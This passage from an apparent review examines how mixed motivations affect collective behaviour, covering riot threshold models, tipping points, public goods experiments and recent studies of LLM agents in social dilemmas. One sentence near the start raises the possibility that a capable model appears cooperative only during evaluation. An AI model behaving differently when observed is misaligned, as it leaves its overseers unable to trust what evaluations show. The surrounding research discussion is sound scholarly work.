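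Some people expect competition to produce cooperation without any special design, since users will abandon systems that behave badly. Trivedi and colleagues reply that this only works when agents deal repeatedly with partners they can identify and have a working system of reputation. AI agents often lack these conditions. Tit-for-tat has the same weakness, because it can't punish a partner it doesn't recognise. Others would train AI systems to be cooperative. Trivedi and colleagues reply that such training usually relies on a fixed body of human feedback, and that a capable model may learn to appear cooperative only during evaluation.

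Critics also say that current AI hasn't caused a catastrophic failure of coordination, so researchers should wait for evidence. Trivedi and colleagues respond by pointing to polarisation from recommendation systems and to pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high, and warn that a technology may be too entrenched to change by the time the harm is obvious. The last objection is that existing laws might be enough to govern AI, as they are for other technologies. Trivedi and colleagues respond that cars became safer through seatbelts and crumple zones as well as liability, and that a capable AI system could find gaps in the rules faster than regulators can close them.

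## Whether diverse motivations make a system harder to predict

A forecaster may know roughly what most members of a group want but be wrong about a few. This small error can ruin the forecast if a few unusual agents can redirect the whole group. It hardly matters when individual differences average out, and a varied group may then even be easier to forecast than a uniform one. Both cases occur, and fairly simple models show what distinguishes them.

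### One threshold in a crowd of 100

The best-known example of a few people redirecting a group comes from sociology. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square, each deciding whether to join a riot. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before that person does. People who want to riot, or have little to fear from arrest, have low thresholds.

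Suppose one person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second, and those two bring in the third, until all 100 have joined. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, so the riot ends with one participant. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what people want from what their group does, since newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in one case and a lone troublemaker in the other.

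To calculate the result for any crowd, let F(r) be the share of people whose threshold is at or below r. If a share r has joined so far, F(r) will have joined after the next step, and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this to thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. In a large crowd, the formula gives:

| Standard deviation of thresholds | Share who end up rioting |
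|---|---|
| 0 (everyone's threshold is 25) | 0 |
| 10 | About 1% |
| 12 | About 4% |
| 13 | Nearly 100% |
| 50 | About 90% |

The jump comes at a standard deviation of about 12.2. A forecaster who can't tell 12 from 13 can't predict whether there will be a riot, but one who estimates 30 can be off by 10 and still predict the outcome correctly. More variety therefore makes the crowd harder to predict only near a critical value.

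The example also assumes that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make the group's behaviour less sensitive to its exact composition, and so more predictable. Suppose each of the 99 bystanders in the altered crowd has a 1% chance at every step of joining regardless of their threshold. The chance that at least one joins is about 63% per step, and one is enough to restart the chain. Both crowds would then almost certainly end in a full riot.

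### Complements and substitutes

An action is a strategic complement if one agent taking it gives others more reason to take it, as with joining a riot. It is a strategic substitute if it gives others less reason to take it, as with driving on a busy road. The economists Camerer and Fehr argue in *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?* (2006) that these incentives determine which minority prevails. A selfish minority can produce an uncooperative outcome if its behaviour gives the majority a reason to copy it, and a cooperative minority can produce a cooperative one if it gives selfish people a reason to cooperate.

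Changing only the order of moves can switch a system from one case to the other. In the earlier population with 75% fair-minded players, the selfish quarter made everyone defect when both players moved at once. Suppose instead that one player moves first and the other sees that move before replying. Fair-minded second movers match the first move, and selfish ones defect. A selfish first mover gets 1 by defecting and an average of 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 by cooperating, so it cooperates. A fair-minded first mover values cooperating at 1.5 on average and defecting at 1, so it also cooperates. As a result, every first mover and three-quarters of second movers cooperate.

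If only 40% of players are fair-minded, a selfish first mover still cooperates, since its expected payoff from cooperating is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, compared with 1 from defecting. A fair-minded first mover defects, because being exploited bothers it much more. Someone who predicted each player's move from its motivation alone would get both first movers wrong.

### Putting like-minded people together

Conditional cooperators contribute more to a common project when others contribute more, so their contributions should depend on who is grouped with whom. Gächter and Thöni (2005), in *Social Learning and Voluntary Cooperation Among Like-Minded People*, tested this with 231 students in St. Gallen, Switzerland. The students played a public goods game in groups of three, and each had 20 units to contribute or keep.

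The students first made a single contribution without knowing that it would affect anything later. In some sessions, Gächter and Thöni then put the three highest contributors in one group, the next three in another, and so on. They told the students what their new partners had contributed and had each group play ten rounds. In the other sessions they formed groups at random. Average contributions over the ten rounds were:

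| | Sorted groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 13.9 | 9.5 |
| Most cooperative third | 18.4 | 14.1 |
| Middle third | 15.0 | 9.7 |

They ranked the sorted groups by initial contribution but the random groups by their later contributions. Even when selected with hindsight in this way, the top random groups gave less than the top sorted groups. A forecaster who knew the mix of people but not how they were grouped would have missed an increase of nearly half in total contributions.

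Gächter and Thöni expected groups of free riders to give very little. These people had given 0.8 units on average at first, but judging by the figures, they gave about 8 when grouped together, and their cooperation collapsed only at the end. They may have realised that there was nobody to exploit and that they could earn money only by cooperating for a while. A group of similar people can still be hard to predict if the forecaster misunderstands how they will respond to each other.

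In further sessions, players could pay one unit to take three from another member. Random groups then gave 16.4 units on average and differed much less from one another, so the mix of members mattered less. Punishment helped sorted free riders far less, and they gave 8.8 units, compared with 14.1 in the least cooperative random groups. These comparisons rest on few groups, with only six in each third of the sorted sessions without punishment.

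### How large a committed minority has to be

Gächter and Thöni's students could all adjust to each other, but other experimenters have added people who never adjust and measured how many it takes to change what everyone else does. For *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs and each typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name, and the researchers then added confederates who always used a different one.

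When confederates made up less than 25% of a group, an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. When confederates made up 25% to 27%, between 72% and 100% of the others were using it, and at 31% all of them were. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough to turn failure into success.

A simple calculation shows why the change is so abrupt. Suppose people remember their last 12 meetings and use whichever name came up more often, tossing a coin if there is a tie. In a large group with 20% confederates, fewer than 2% of the others will happen to remember the new name more often than the old one. With 24%, use of the new name levels off at about 7% of the others. With 25%, each rise in use leads to a further rise until the new name takes over. Centola and colleagues' model puts the tipping point at 24.3% for large groups. They stress that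 25% is not universal, since the tipping point rises when people remember more meetings.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game with language models from 2023 and 2024. Each group was made up of copies of one model. The copies chose between the letters Q and M and received a record of their recent meetings. Groups that started without a convention settled on M more often than on Q. The researchers then started groups with everyone using one letter and added agents committed to the other.

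| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to replace M | Committed agents needed to replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because the Llama 3 agents had a record of three meetings and the others had five. Even so, they range from 0 to 67%, so the human figure is not a reliable guide to a new model. The Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents.

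Testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed this. A Llama 3.1 agent with no record chose each letter about half the time, but all 40 of the groups that started without a convention settled on M. The bias appeared only after agents had interacted. An agent that had twice failed to match, playing M and then Q, chose M next 85% of the time. An agent with the same record but the letters swapped chose Q only 45% of the time. Because every agent shared this bias, it accumulated, whereas different biases might have cancelled out. So even though the groups were uniform, a forecaster had to run a whole group to find out what it would do.

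### A bar with room for 60

Arthur's *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994) describes a situation in which variety has the opposite effect. Each Thursday, 100 people decide whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Those who go enjoy the evening if 60 or fewer people come, and wish they had stayed home if more do. They all know past attendance but not each other's plans.

A rule for forecasting attendance gives wrong forecasts if everybody uses it. Suppose everyone expects the same number as last week. After a week with 40 people, all 100 go. The next week they all expect 100, so nobody goes, and the week after that all 100 go again.

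Arthur gave each simulated person a different collection of rules for predicting attendance, such as repeating last week's figure, averaging recent weeks or continuing the trend. Each person acted on whichever of their rules had recently been most accurate. Average attendance stayed near 60, although people kept changing rules. Arthur explains that if 70% of the rules in use predicted more than 60 for some time, only about 30 people would come. The low forecasts would then prove right, people would switch to them, and attendance would rise.

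This example supports the averaging view less than it appears to, because all the people at El Farol want the same thing and differ only in their expectations. Varied expectations also make attendance steadier without making every forecast easier. When everyone uses the same rule, attendance swings between 0 and 100, but an outsider who knows the rule can predict the swings perfectly.

Some uncertainty remains when people follow varied rules. Zambrano showed in 2004 that attendance in Arthur's simulation is spread out much as it would be in an equilibrium where people choose at random. If each of the 100 people goes with an independent probability of 60%, attendance is within five of 60 in about 74% of weeks, so the owner can plan supplies. But attendance exceeds 60 in about 46% of weeks, so a customer can hardly tell whether to come. A guess that a particular person will go is right 60%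 of the time.

### Why the riot tips and the bar doesn't

People at the bar could also differ in what they want. Suppose their tolerances for crowds are 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99, the same 100 numbers as the riot thresholds, and each person goes if they expect attendance no higher than their tolerance. If everyone expects 50, the 50 people with tolerances from 50 to 99 go, and the forecast is right. Changing one tolerance from 1 to 2 has no effect here, although the same change to a threshold stopped the riot. Changing one person's tolerance can't change attendance at a given forecast by more than one.

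The difference lies in how people respond to each other. Suppose a forecaster overlooks one participant, and each participant brings in b others on average, with b negative if participants keep others away. The total error is 1 + b + b² + …, which equals 1/(1 − b) when b is between −1 and 1. If b is 0.8, overlooking one participant produces an error of five. If b is −0.8, the error is about 0.56. In the riot with thresholds from 0 to 99, each person who joins brings in one more, so b is 1 and only the size of the crowd limits the error.

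Complements alone are therefore not enough for a few agents to redirect a large group. With b at 0.8, independent errors about 10,000 people mostly cancel out, and the very small average error that remains is still small when multiplied by five. Small errors can become large when b reaches 1 somewhere along the way, as it does at the tipping points above. Substitutes can also magnify small errors if the response is steep. In Arthur's original bar, everyone has the same limit, so all 100 people stay home when their shared forecast moves from 60 to 61.

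Averaging also requires that people's choices be fairly independent. Suppose each of 100 people goes to the bar in 60% of weeks, and any two people's choices have the same correlation, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they are always identical. Average attendance is 60 in every case, but the typical deviation from it changes a great deal:

| Correlation between any two people | Standard deviation of attendance |
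|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 16 |
| 1 | 49 |

A larger group doesn't solve this. With 10,000 people, the standard deviation is about half a percentage point if they choose independently, but still about 15 points if the correlation between their choices is 0.1. Choices can be correlated because people read the same forecast or because AI agents run on the same model.

Networks matter because they determine whose behaviour each agent sees. Granovetter simulated crowds in which friends counted for more than strangers. The crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99 then most often ended with a single rioter instead of 100, while the altered crowd rarely had more than five or ten. A forecaster who didn't know who was friends with whom could have relied on the forecast for the altered crowd, but not on the forecast for the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99.

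Splitting a population into separate groups can make its total easier to forecast. Suppose many crowds of 100 form at random in a city where thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99. About half of them will have at most one rioter, because nobody with a threshold of 0 turned up or nobody was willing to be second. The police can't tell in advance which crowds these will be, but out of 1,000 separate crowds, the number that stay this quiet will nearly always be between 470 and 530. If the crowds can see each other, chain reactions may spread between them, and the total can stop being this predictable.

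### An experiment on the mixture itself

In many real groups, nobody knows how strongly the members respond to each other or how correlated they are. An experiment could settle such cases by varying the composition of groups while holding everything else fixed. The experimenters would first measure each participant's motivation in a separate task, as Gächter and Thöni did. They would then build two series of groups. In one, the share of unusual members would rise gradually, for example from 0 to 40% in steps of 5 points. In the other, the average motivation would stay the same while the spread around it increased. Without the second series, the experimenters could mistake the effect of a change in the average for an effect of diversity.

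An experiment needs many groups with each composition. Centola and colleagues ran ten groups in total, enough to find a tipping point but too few to measure how much groups with the same composition differ. The two sides make different predictions about this variation. If 24 people cooperate independently, each with a probability of 60%, the cooperation rate varies between groups with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The standard deviation falls to 5 points in groups of 96. If real groups vary much more than this, and larger groups vary just as much as small ones, differences between members are not averaging out. About 30 groups per composition would be enough to estimate the standard deviation to within roughly a quarter of its true value.

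The experimenters should repeat the series with payoffs that make the action a complement in one version and a substitute in another, both on networks and with random pairing. They should also tell only half of the groups who their members are, to separate the effect of the grouping from the effect of knowing about it, since Gächter and Thöni changed both. Before the last batch of groups plays, each side should submit forecasts of the average result and the variation between groups. The side that expects differences to average out would be wrong if one or two extra members shifted most groups at some composition. Smooth changes throughout would show that the side expecting tipping was wrong.

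## Whether AI agents have motivations stable enough to model

The experiment proposed above starts by measuring each participant's motivation. Measuring people is slow, and the results only partly carry over to other games. LLM agents seem easier to measure, since a researcher can run the same model through thousands of games before deployment. But the measurements are useful only if they hold when the wording, the game or the other players change.

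### What takes the place of a motivation

An LLM agent's choices depend mainly on its training, its instructions and its context. Training gives the model general tendencies, which last until the provider updates it. Instructions, such as a request to act for the good of the group, set its goal in a particular case. The context is everything else in the text it receives, including the rules, the names of the actions and the other players' past actions.

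Training, instructions and partners' behaviour can each change how much an agent cooperates. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions contributed more to a common project in the first round than versions without that training. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) raised one model's cooperation rate from 8% to 68% by changing only the instruction. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) found that another model gave about half its usual amount when all its partners were generous.

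An agent with a stable motivation can make different choices in different situations, as the earlier example of a person with constant guilt showed. It should choose the same action when a researcher changes only the phrasing, and adjust its action as its motivation implies when the incentives or partners change. Multiplying every payoff by ten should not change its choice under the altruism and fairness formulas, because their thresholds are ratios of payoff differences.

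### 9,216 strategies written as code

Willis and colleagues studied what happens when hundreds of AI assistants act for different users in a social dilemma. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini at a low reasoning setting. They had each model describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a Python program. The program played every round without further calls to the model, which made groups of 256 practical.

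Half of the requests were for an altruistic, benevolent, collective or prosocial strategy, and the other half were for an individualistic, opportunistic, self-interested or selfish one. Each model wrote 512 strategies of each kind for each of three games, which made 9,216 across all the models.

All three games last 20 rounds, and players learn only how many others cooperated in the previous round. In the public goods game, each contribution is doubled and divided equally among all players. In the collective-risk game, everyone receives a benefit worth twice a single contribution, but only if at least half the players contribute. In the common-pool game, players harvest a resource that grows back, and a defector takes twice as much as a cooperator. If everyone defects while the stock is full, nothing is left for the remaining rounds.

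To profile the programs, Willis and colleagues ran each one against all 5,461 possible histories of the other players' cooperation in a game with four players and seven rounds. The average cooperation rates were:

| Model | Instruction | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Collective | 68% | 79% | 51% |
| | Selfish | 8% | 19% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Collective | 39% | 70% | 33% |
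| | Selfish | 14% | 22% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Collective | 67% | 91% | 67% |
| | Selfish | 9% | 24% | 15% |

The instruction had its intended effect in every case, but the resulting behavior differed between models. In the public goods game, Gemini's typical collective program cooperated roughly as if it required all three other players to have just cooperated. For Claude's and GPT's programs, roughly one other cooperator was enough for them to cooperate.

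These averages mostly reflect the last round, which accounts for 4,096 of the 5,461 histories. In the public goods column, Gemini's selfish programs look only slightly more cooperative than the others, but they cooperated far more in every round before the last.

The eight words also test the effect of rewording. For every model and game, seven of them produced programs closer to those from words of similar meaning than to those from the opposite group. The exception was "collective", which in the common-pool game led all three models to produce programs closer to the selfish ones than to those for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial".

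Willis and colleagues then mixed each model's collective and selfish programs in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. They drew 200 groups for each mixture and scored total welfare from 0% (the worst possible) to 100% (the best). In the public goods game, welfare collapsed for Claude's and GPT's programs when the collective share fell to around 40%, but stayed good for Gemini's even in entirely selfish groups. In the collective-risk game, high welfare required about 40% collective programs for Claude, 45% for GPT and 50% for Gemini.

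Gemini also did well in the common-pool game with every mixture in groups of four. But in groups of 64, even its all-collective groups reached only 50%. Claude's and GPT's collective groups did well at every size. A developer who tested Gemini only in small groups would have missed this decline.

### Why large groups became selfish

In the last part of the study, 512 simulated users each had a model and an attitude, collective or selfish. In each generation they played at least four games in random groups of 4 or 64. Each user then compared payoffs with another user and sometimes copied that user's model and attitude. The chance of copying was 50% if both had earned the same, and 52.5% if the other user had earned more by a tenth of the possible payoff range. A user who switched received a new program from the set for that model and attitude, since real users seldom see the strategy their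 assistant follows. A few users also changed model or attitude at random.

Willis and colleagues ran this 100 times for each game and group size, for 2,000 generations each time. The averages over the last 100 generations were:

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
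| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

The 23% score in the collective-risk game is no better than the roughly 24% it would be if everyone defected. A group that falls one contributor short scores zero, because its contributors have wasted their money.

Willis and colleagues think group selection probably explains why small groups did better. If half the users are collective, one in 16 random groups of four contains only collective users. These groups earn a lot, so others copy their members. Groups of 64 all have nearly the same mixture, and within any group the selfish programs usually earn more.

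Lucky groupings may not be the whole explanation. They should matter less when each user plays more games per generation, but raising the number from 4 to 16 left the collective share at 40% in the public goods game and lowered it only to 54% in the common-pool game. The incentives also change with group size. A contribution to the public good costs 1 and returns 2/n to the contributor in a group of n. In a group of four, the contributor breaks even if the contribution leads one other player to contribute later. In a group of 64, it would have to lead 31 others to do so. Many of the programs respond to how many others cooperated, which one player can noticeably affect in a group of four but hardly at all in a group of 64.

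Willis and colleagues call this analysis "structural rather than predictive". It identifies the mixtures that imitation leads towards, but doesn't estimate how long a real population would take to reach them. Real users may also be loyal to a brand, find switching expensive or difficult, or care about more than the payoff. When the researchers varied how strongly users responded to payoffs, stronger responses generally left fewer collective users, but large groups remained at greater risk of poor outcomes.

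The method also guarantees some stability, because a program can't change its rules halfway through a game. An agent that chooses each move separately might be less consistent.

### Paying when nothing is at stake

Huynh and colleagues did ask for each move separately, in 3,950 games with five models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. In their version of the collective-risk game, six players start with 40 units each and can pay 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, they keep what they have left. If it falls short, there is a known probability that everyone loses what they have left.

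An equal share of the target is 20, which leaves each player with 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each player has an average of 36 when the risk is 10% and 4 when it is 90%. Reaching the target is therefore worthwhile only if the risk is above 50%. Six copies of the same model paid these average amounts per player:

| Model | Usual prompt, no risk | Usual prompt, average of 10% and 90% risk | Own cash stated as the goal, no risk | Same, 10% risk | Same, 90% risk |
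|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| Best for the group | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

With the usual prompt, every model except Grok paid almost the same amount at every positive level of risk. Very strong risk aversion could explain that, but not why four of the five models paid when there was no risk. Altruism doesn't explain those payments either, because they helped nobody. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a player would throw money away to be level with the others only if its guilt (β) exceeded 1, and their highest estimate was 0.6.

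Most of these habits persisted when the prompt was reworded. Two paraphrases of the rules made little difference to four of the models, though one paraphrase cut Grok's payments from about 35 to 21. Deleting two hints about an equal split had no effect on Gemini but almost doubled Qwen's payments, to 35. The last three columns of the table show a larger change, which occurred when the prompt said that only the player's own cash mattered. Claude and Gemini then almost stopped paying at zero risk, but only GPT moved from paying little at 10% risk to paying a full share at 90%.

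Huynh and colleagues also asked the models, in separate calls, whether paying or keeping the money would earn more on average. Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly and adjusted their answers as the risk changed, but their payments hardly changed. A questionnaire about incentives would therefore have predicted their play poorly.

In another 1,000 games, each model played with five scripted partners. The models chose the best response in 186 of these games, and each time it happened to be the equal share. They did react to their partners. For every model except Grok, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in payments, and risk explained at most 5%. Risk would have explained half of the variation for a player who always chose the best response.

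A model might reasonably pay early on to learn how its partners behave, so payments made after the result is settled are more revealing. With partners who always paid 0 or always paid 4, Claude, Gemini and GPT wasted at most about one unit per game on these late payments, while Qwen and Grok wasted between 8 and 16. The players had to add up the pool themselves, so arithmetic errors may explain some of the waste.

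Huynh and colleagues also simulated imitation, and at moderate and high risk their larger populations favoured Gemini, which contributes its equal share. This is compatible with the drift to selfishness in Willis and colleagues' simulations, because those enlarged the groups that played together, while Huynh and colleagues kept groups at six players and enlarged only the surrounding population. When the whole population was one group of six, imitation favoured Qwen, which earned more than its partners by contributing less, even though the group often failed. In a population of 30, groups of Gemini players could succeed and earn more than groups that Qwen players had caused to fail.

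### The same level of reasoning in every round

Teo found similar rigidity in older and smaller models, the Qwen 2.5 family from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The study covered 360 combinations of model size, randomness, numerical precision, training and framing. In a four-player public goods game, human contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every size.

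When the largest model was told what the other players would give, it matched them about as closely as human conditional cooperators do. It also gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end. But telling it that the current round was the last almost never lowered its contribution. Teo concludes that these models recall a level of strategic reasoning that suits the general kind of game and don't update it as play goes on.

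The guessing game supports this only loosely. Most of the models' guesses fell as size increased, as deeper level-k reasoning would predict, but the largest model guessed 44.44 at every randomness setting. That is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, which isn't one of the level-k guesses given earlier. The 3-billion-parameter model guessed about 0.9 when stored at low precision and about 44.5 at higher precision, although precision had no clear effect overall in the public goods game. The study is a working draft and covers only one model family. Teo notes that more capable models in a benchmark by Affonso did defect in the last round.

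### Provider or prompt

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) compared GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three kinds of prompt. One described the game in technical terms, one disguised it as an everyday situation such as a trade negotiation, and one had the model criticise and rewrite its first answer. In simulated populations of 12 agents, successful attitudes then spread until only one was left. The simulation ran 500 times for each of 48 conditions.

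When the three attitudes started in equal proportions, aggressive strategies took over in 2% to 27% of runs, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Cooperative strategies won most often for ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. That count is less informative than it seems, because cooperative and neutral strategies in many cases almost always cooperated with each other, so which of them survived was a matter of chance. With Claude and the technical prompt, for example, cooperative and neutral strategies each won 49% of runs.

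In Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Not a Monolith*, the same design covers four models from Chinese laboratories, with GPT-5.4 Mini translating every strategy into code. In the earlier study each provider's own model did the translation, so differences in coding skill could have affected the results. The table shows how often aggression took over when eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive:

| Model | Technical prompt | Everyday situation | Self-revised |
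|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 32% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 65% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 60% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22% | 46% | 28% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37% | 48% | 44% |
| Qwen3-Max | 19% | 36% | 43% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 17% | 57% | 38% |
| GLM-5.1 | 45% | 70% | 55% |

The prompt appears to matter about as much as the provider, which Zúñiga Bolívar calls the strongest correlate of the outcome. Averaged over the eight models, aggression won 27% of runs with the technical prompt, 52% with the everyday situation and 48% after self-revision. Averaged over the three prompts, the rate ranged from 32% to 57% across models. The prompt can also reverse a ranking, since Kimi resisted aggression better than DeepSeek with the technical prompt and worse with the everyday one.

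The differences between laboratories are probably real for the strategies tested. With equal starting numbers and the technical prompt, aggressive strategies won 1% of runs for Qwen, 2% for Kimi, 8% for GLM and 9% for DeepSeek, and four of the six pairwise differences were statistically significant. The average was 5% for both the Chinese and the Western models, so a model's country of origin did not help predict the outcome here. When a different model retranslated about a tenth of the strategies, the aggressive share changed by at most four percentage points.

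However, all 500 runs in a condition drew on the same 75 strategies. The runs show that these sets of strategies differ, but not how much another 75 strategies from the same model would differ from the first 75. Zúñiga Bolívar acknowledges this limit.

### Human averages from players unlike humans

Researchers who use LLM agents as stand-ins for people need the agents to behave like people, which requires more than consistency. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, tested whether LLM agents do this by comparing them with the players in the 2012 experiment described earlier, in which over 1,200 people played a Prisoner's Dilemma on networks. They put the agents on the same two networks, a regular grid of 625 players and a network of 604 players with 2 to 16 neighbours each.

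A player earned 7 from each neighbour when both cooperated and 10 for defecting on a cooperator. A player facing a defector earned 0 either way, so cooperating lost nothing. This is a milder dilemma than the one with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

The researchers first tried nine models with publicly available weights on the grid, and their cooperation rates differed widely. They chose a version of Llama 4 for the main comparison because its average rate was closest to the human average. As with people, cooperation fell at first and then levelled off, and it was about equally common on both networks. This similarity is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be, because the researchers had picked the model for its fit on the grid.

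Each condition also had a version in which players' neighbours changed every round. The figures below are average cooperation rates, with the standard deviation between individuals in brackets:

| Network | People | LLM agents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 37% (17) | 29% (7) |
| Grid, changing neighbours | 29% (21) | 24% (5) |
| Varied network, fixed neighbours | 41% (16) | 31% (15) |
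| Varied network, changing neighbours | 32% (21) | 36% (9) |

The agents varied less than people did in all four conditions, and much less in three of them. In at least two conditions, imaginary players who all tossed the same weighted coin would have matched the human spread better than the LLM agents did.

The agents also followed different rules from humans. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues compared how likely players were to cooperate given their own last move and the share of their neighbours who had cooperated. On the grid with fixed neighbours, agents that had just cooperated typically differed from humans by about 40 percentage points in their probability of cooperating again. After a defection, the neighbours' cooperation had the opposite effect on agents from the one it had on humans. Making a fifth of the agents choose at random reduced some of these differences but didn't remove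 them.

Such differences matter most for predicting the effects of a rule change. On the varied network, people cooperated less when their neighbours kept changing, while the LLM agents cooperated more. Models failed to match people in other studies too. Teo reports that letting players punish each other raised human contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens but slightly lowered the models' contributions. In the original collective-risk experiment, which Huynh and colleagues cite, human groups reached the target in half their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%. Gemini reached the target in every game at both risk levels.

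LLM agents may still help researchers try out an experimental design or roughly estimate an average under conditions similar to ones they have already checked with people. Mixing different agents can also restore some variety. In the guessing game, Teo raised the relative spread of guesses from 0.109 to 0.179 by pooling several model settings, compared with 0.200 for people. But agents might vary as much as people do for different reasons, so predictions about a new policy would still need to be tested on people.

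### Stable habits and unstable motives

The best evidence for stable dispositions comes from tests that make small changes within one kind of game. In Huynh and colleagues' study, most of the models paid the same amounts when the rules were paraphrased. In Willis and colleagues' study, replacing words with synonyms mostly produced similar programs, and the collective instruction increased cooperation for every model in every game. An operator who keeps the prompt, the game and the model version fixed can probably forecast an LLM agent's average behaviour quite well.

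This looks more like a habit than a motivation. Paying an equal share at zero risk, or after the pool can no longer reach its target, doesn't follow from any of the motives introduced earlier. A forecaster who inferred strong altruism from Claude's payments would have expected them to continue after the prompt mentioned personal cash, but at zero risk they almost disappeared. If the new instruction changed the agent's motivation, the forecaster has to model the instruction as well as the agent, and allow for small differences in how users phrase it.

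Payoff size and prompt language also make agents' motivations harder to model. Huynh and colleagues cite research in which cooperation in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas rose with the stakes. In a one-shot dilemma, selfish players who made fewer mistakes at higher stakes would cooperate less, so fewer mistakes would not explain such a rise there. They also cite FAIRGAME, a system that has language models play standard games, whose results varied with the language of the prompt. Both Huynh and colleagues and Zúñiga Bolívar used only English prompts, so their figures may not apply to the same models in Vietnamese or Chinese.

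Model updates can also make old measurements obsolete. Teo reports that Akata and colleagues, in a 2025 paper on older models, found that a capable model did well in repeated games that reward self-interest but poorly in games that require coordination. That result is now mainly of historical interest. Zúñiga Bolívar compared newer models with their predecessors and found almost no change for Claude when the attitudes started in equal numbers. With an aggressive majority and the same technical prompt, however, aggression won 36% of runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 12% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. For OpenAI's models, the figure was 66% with ChatGPT-4o and 22% with GPT-5.4 Mini. The figures for the older models probably rest on only 100 runs each, but the gaps are still too large to be explained by chance in the simulations alone.

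### Forecasting the other 155 mixtures

These disagreements would be easier to settle if researchers published forecasts before running new mixtures. Five models can fill six places in 210 ways, ignoring the order of the places. Huynh and colleagues tested the five groups with one model and the 50 with two, which leaves 155 mixtures of three or more models.

The simplest forecast adds up what each model pays when it plays with copies of itself. Qwen usually pays 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, for a total of 18. Five Gemini players and one Qwen would therefore pay 5 × 20 + 18 = 118, just short of the target, and these groups failed in 19 of 30 games. One Grok and five Qwen players would pay about 35 + 5 × 18 = 125, and most of those groups succeeded. The forecast is less accurate for individual payments. It predicts that GPT will pay 20 when playing with five Grok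 players, but GPT paid 10.5.

A better model would use the 55 tested mixtures to forecast both the success rate and each model's payments in the other 155. It should beat both the simple sum and a forecast that uses the prompt but not which models are present. With 30 games per mixture, the standard error of a success rate near 50% is about nine points. That is too imprecise to compare the methods on a single mixture, but the results from all 155 would show clearly which is more accurate.

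The researchers should then repeat the test without measuring the models again, each time changing one thing: the wording, the language, the scale of the payoffs, the level of risk or the model version. If the forecasts succeeded only under the original conditions, the models would have stable habits that a forecaster must measure again for each new use. If the forecasts stayed accurate after rewording and rescaling, and also predicted how payments change with risk, that would be good evidence that something like a motivation can be measured in advance. Testing the models in a different game, such as the public goods game, would show whether that motivation carries over. If the forecasts were no more accurate than the forecast that ignores which model is playing, measuring each model separately would have added nothing.

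## Whether results from simple games hold for deployed AI agents

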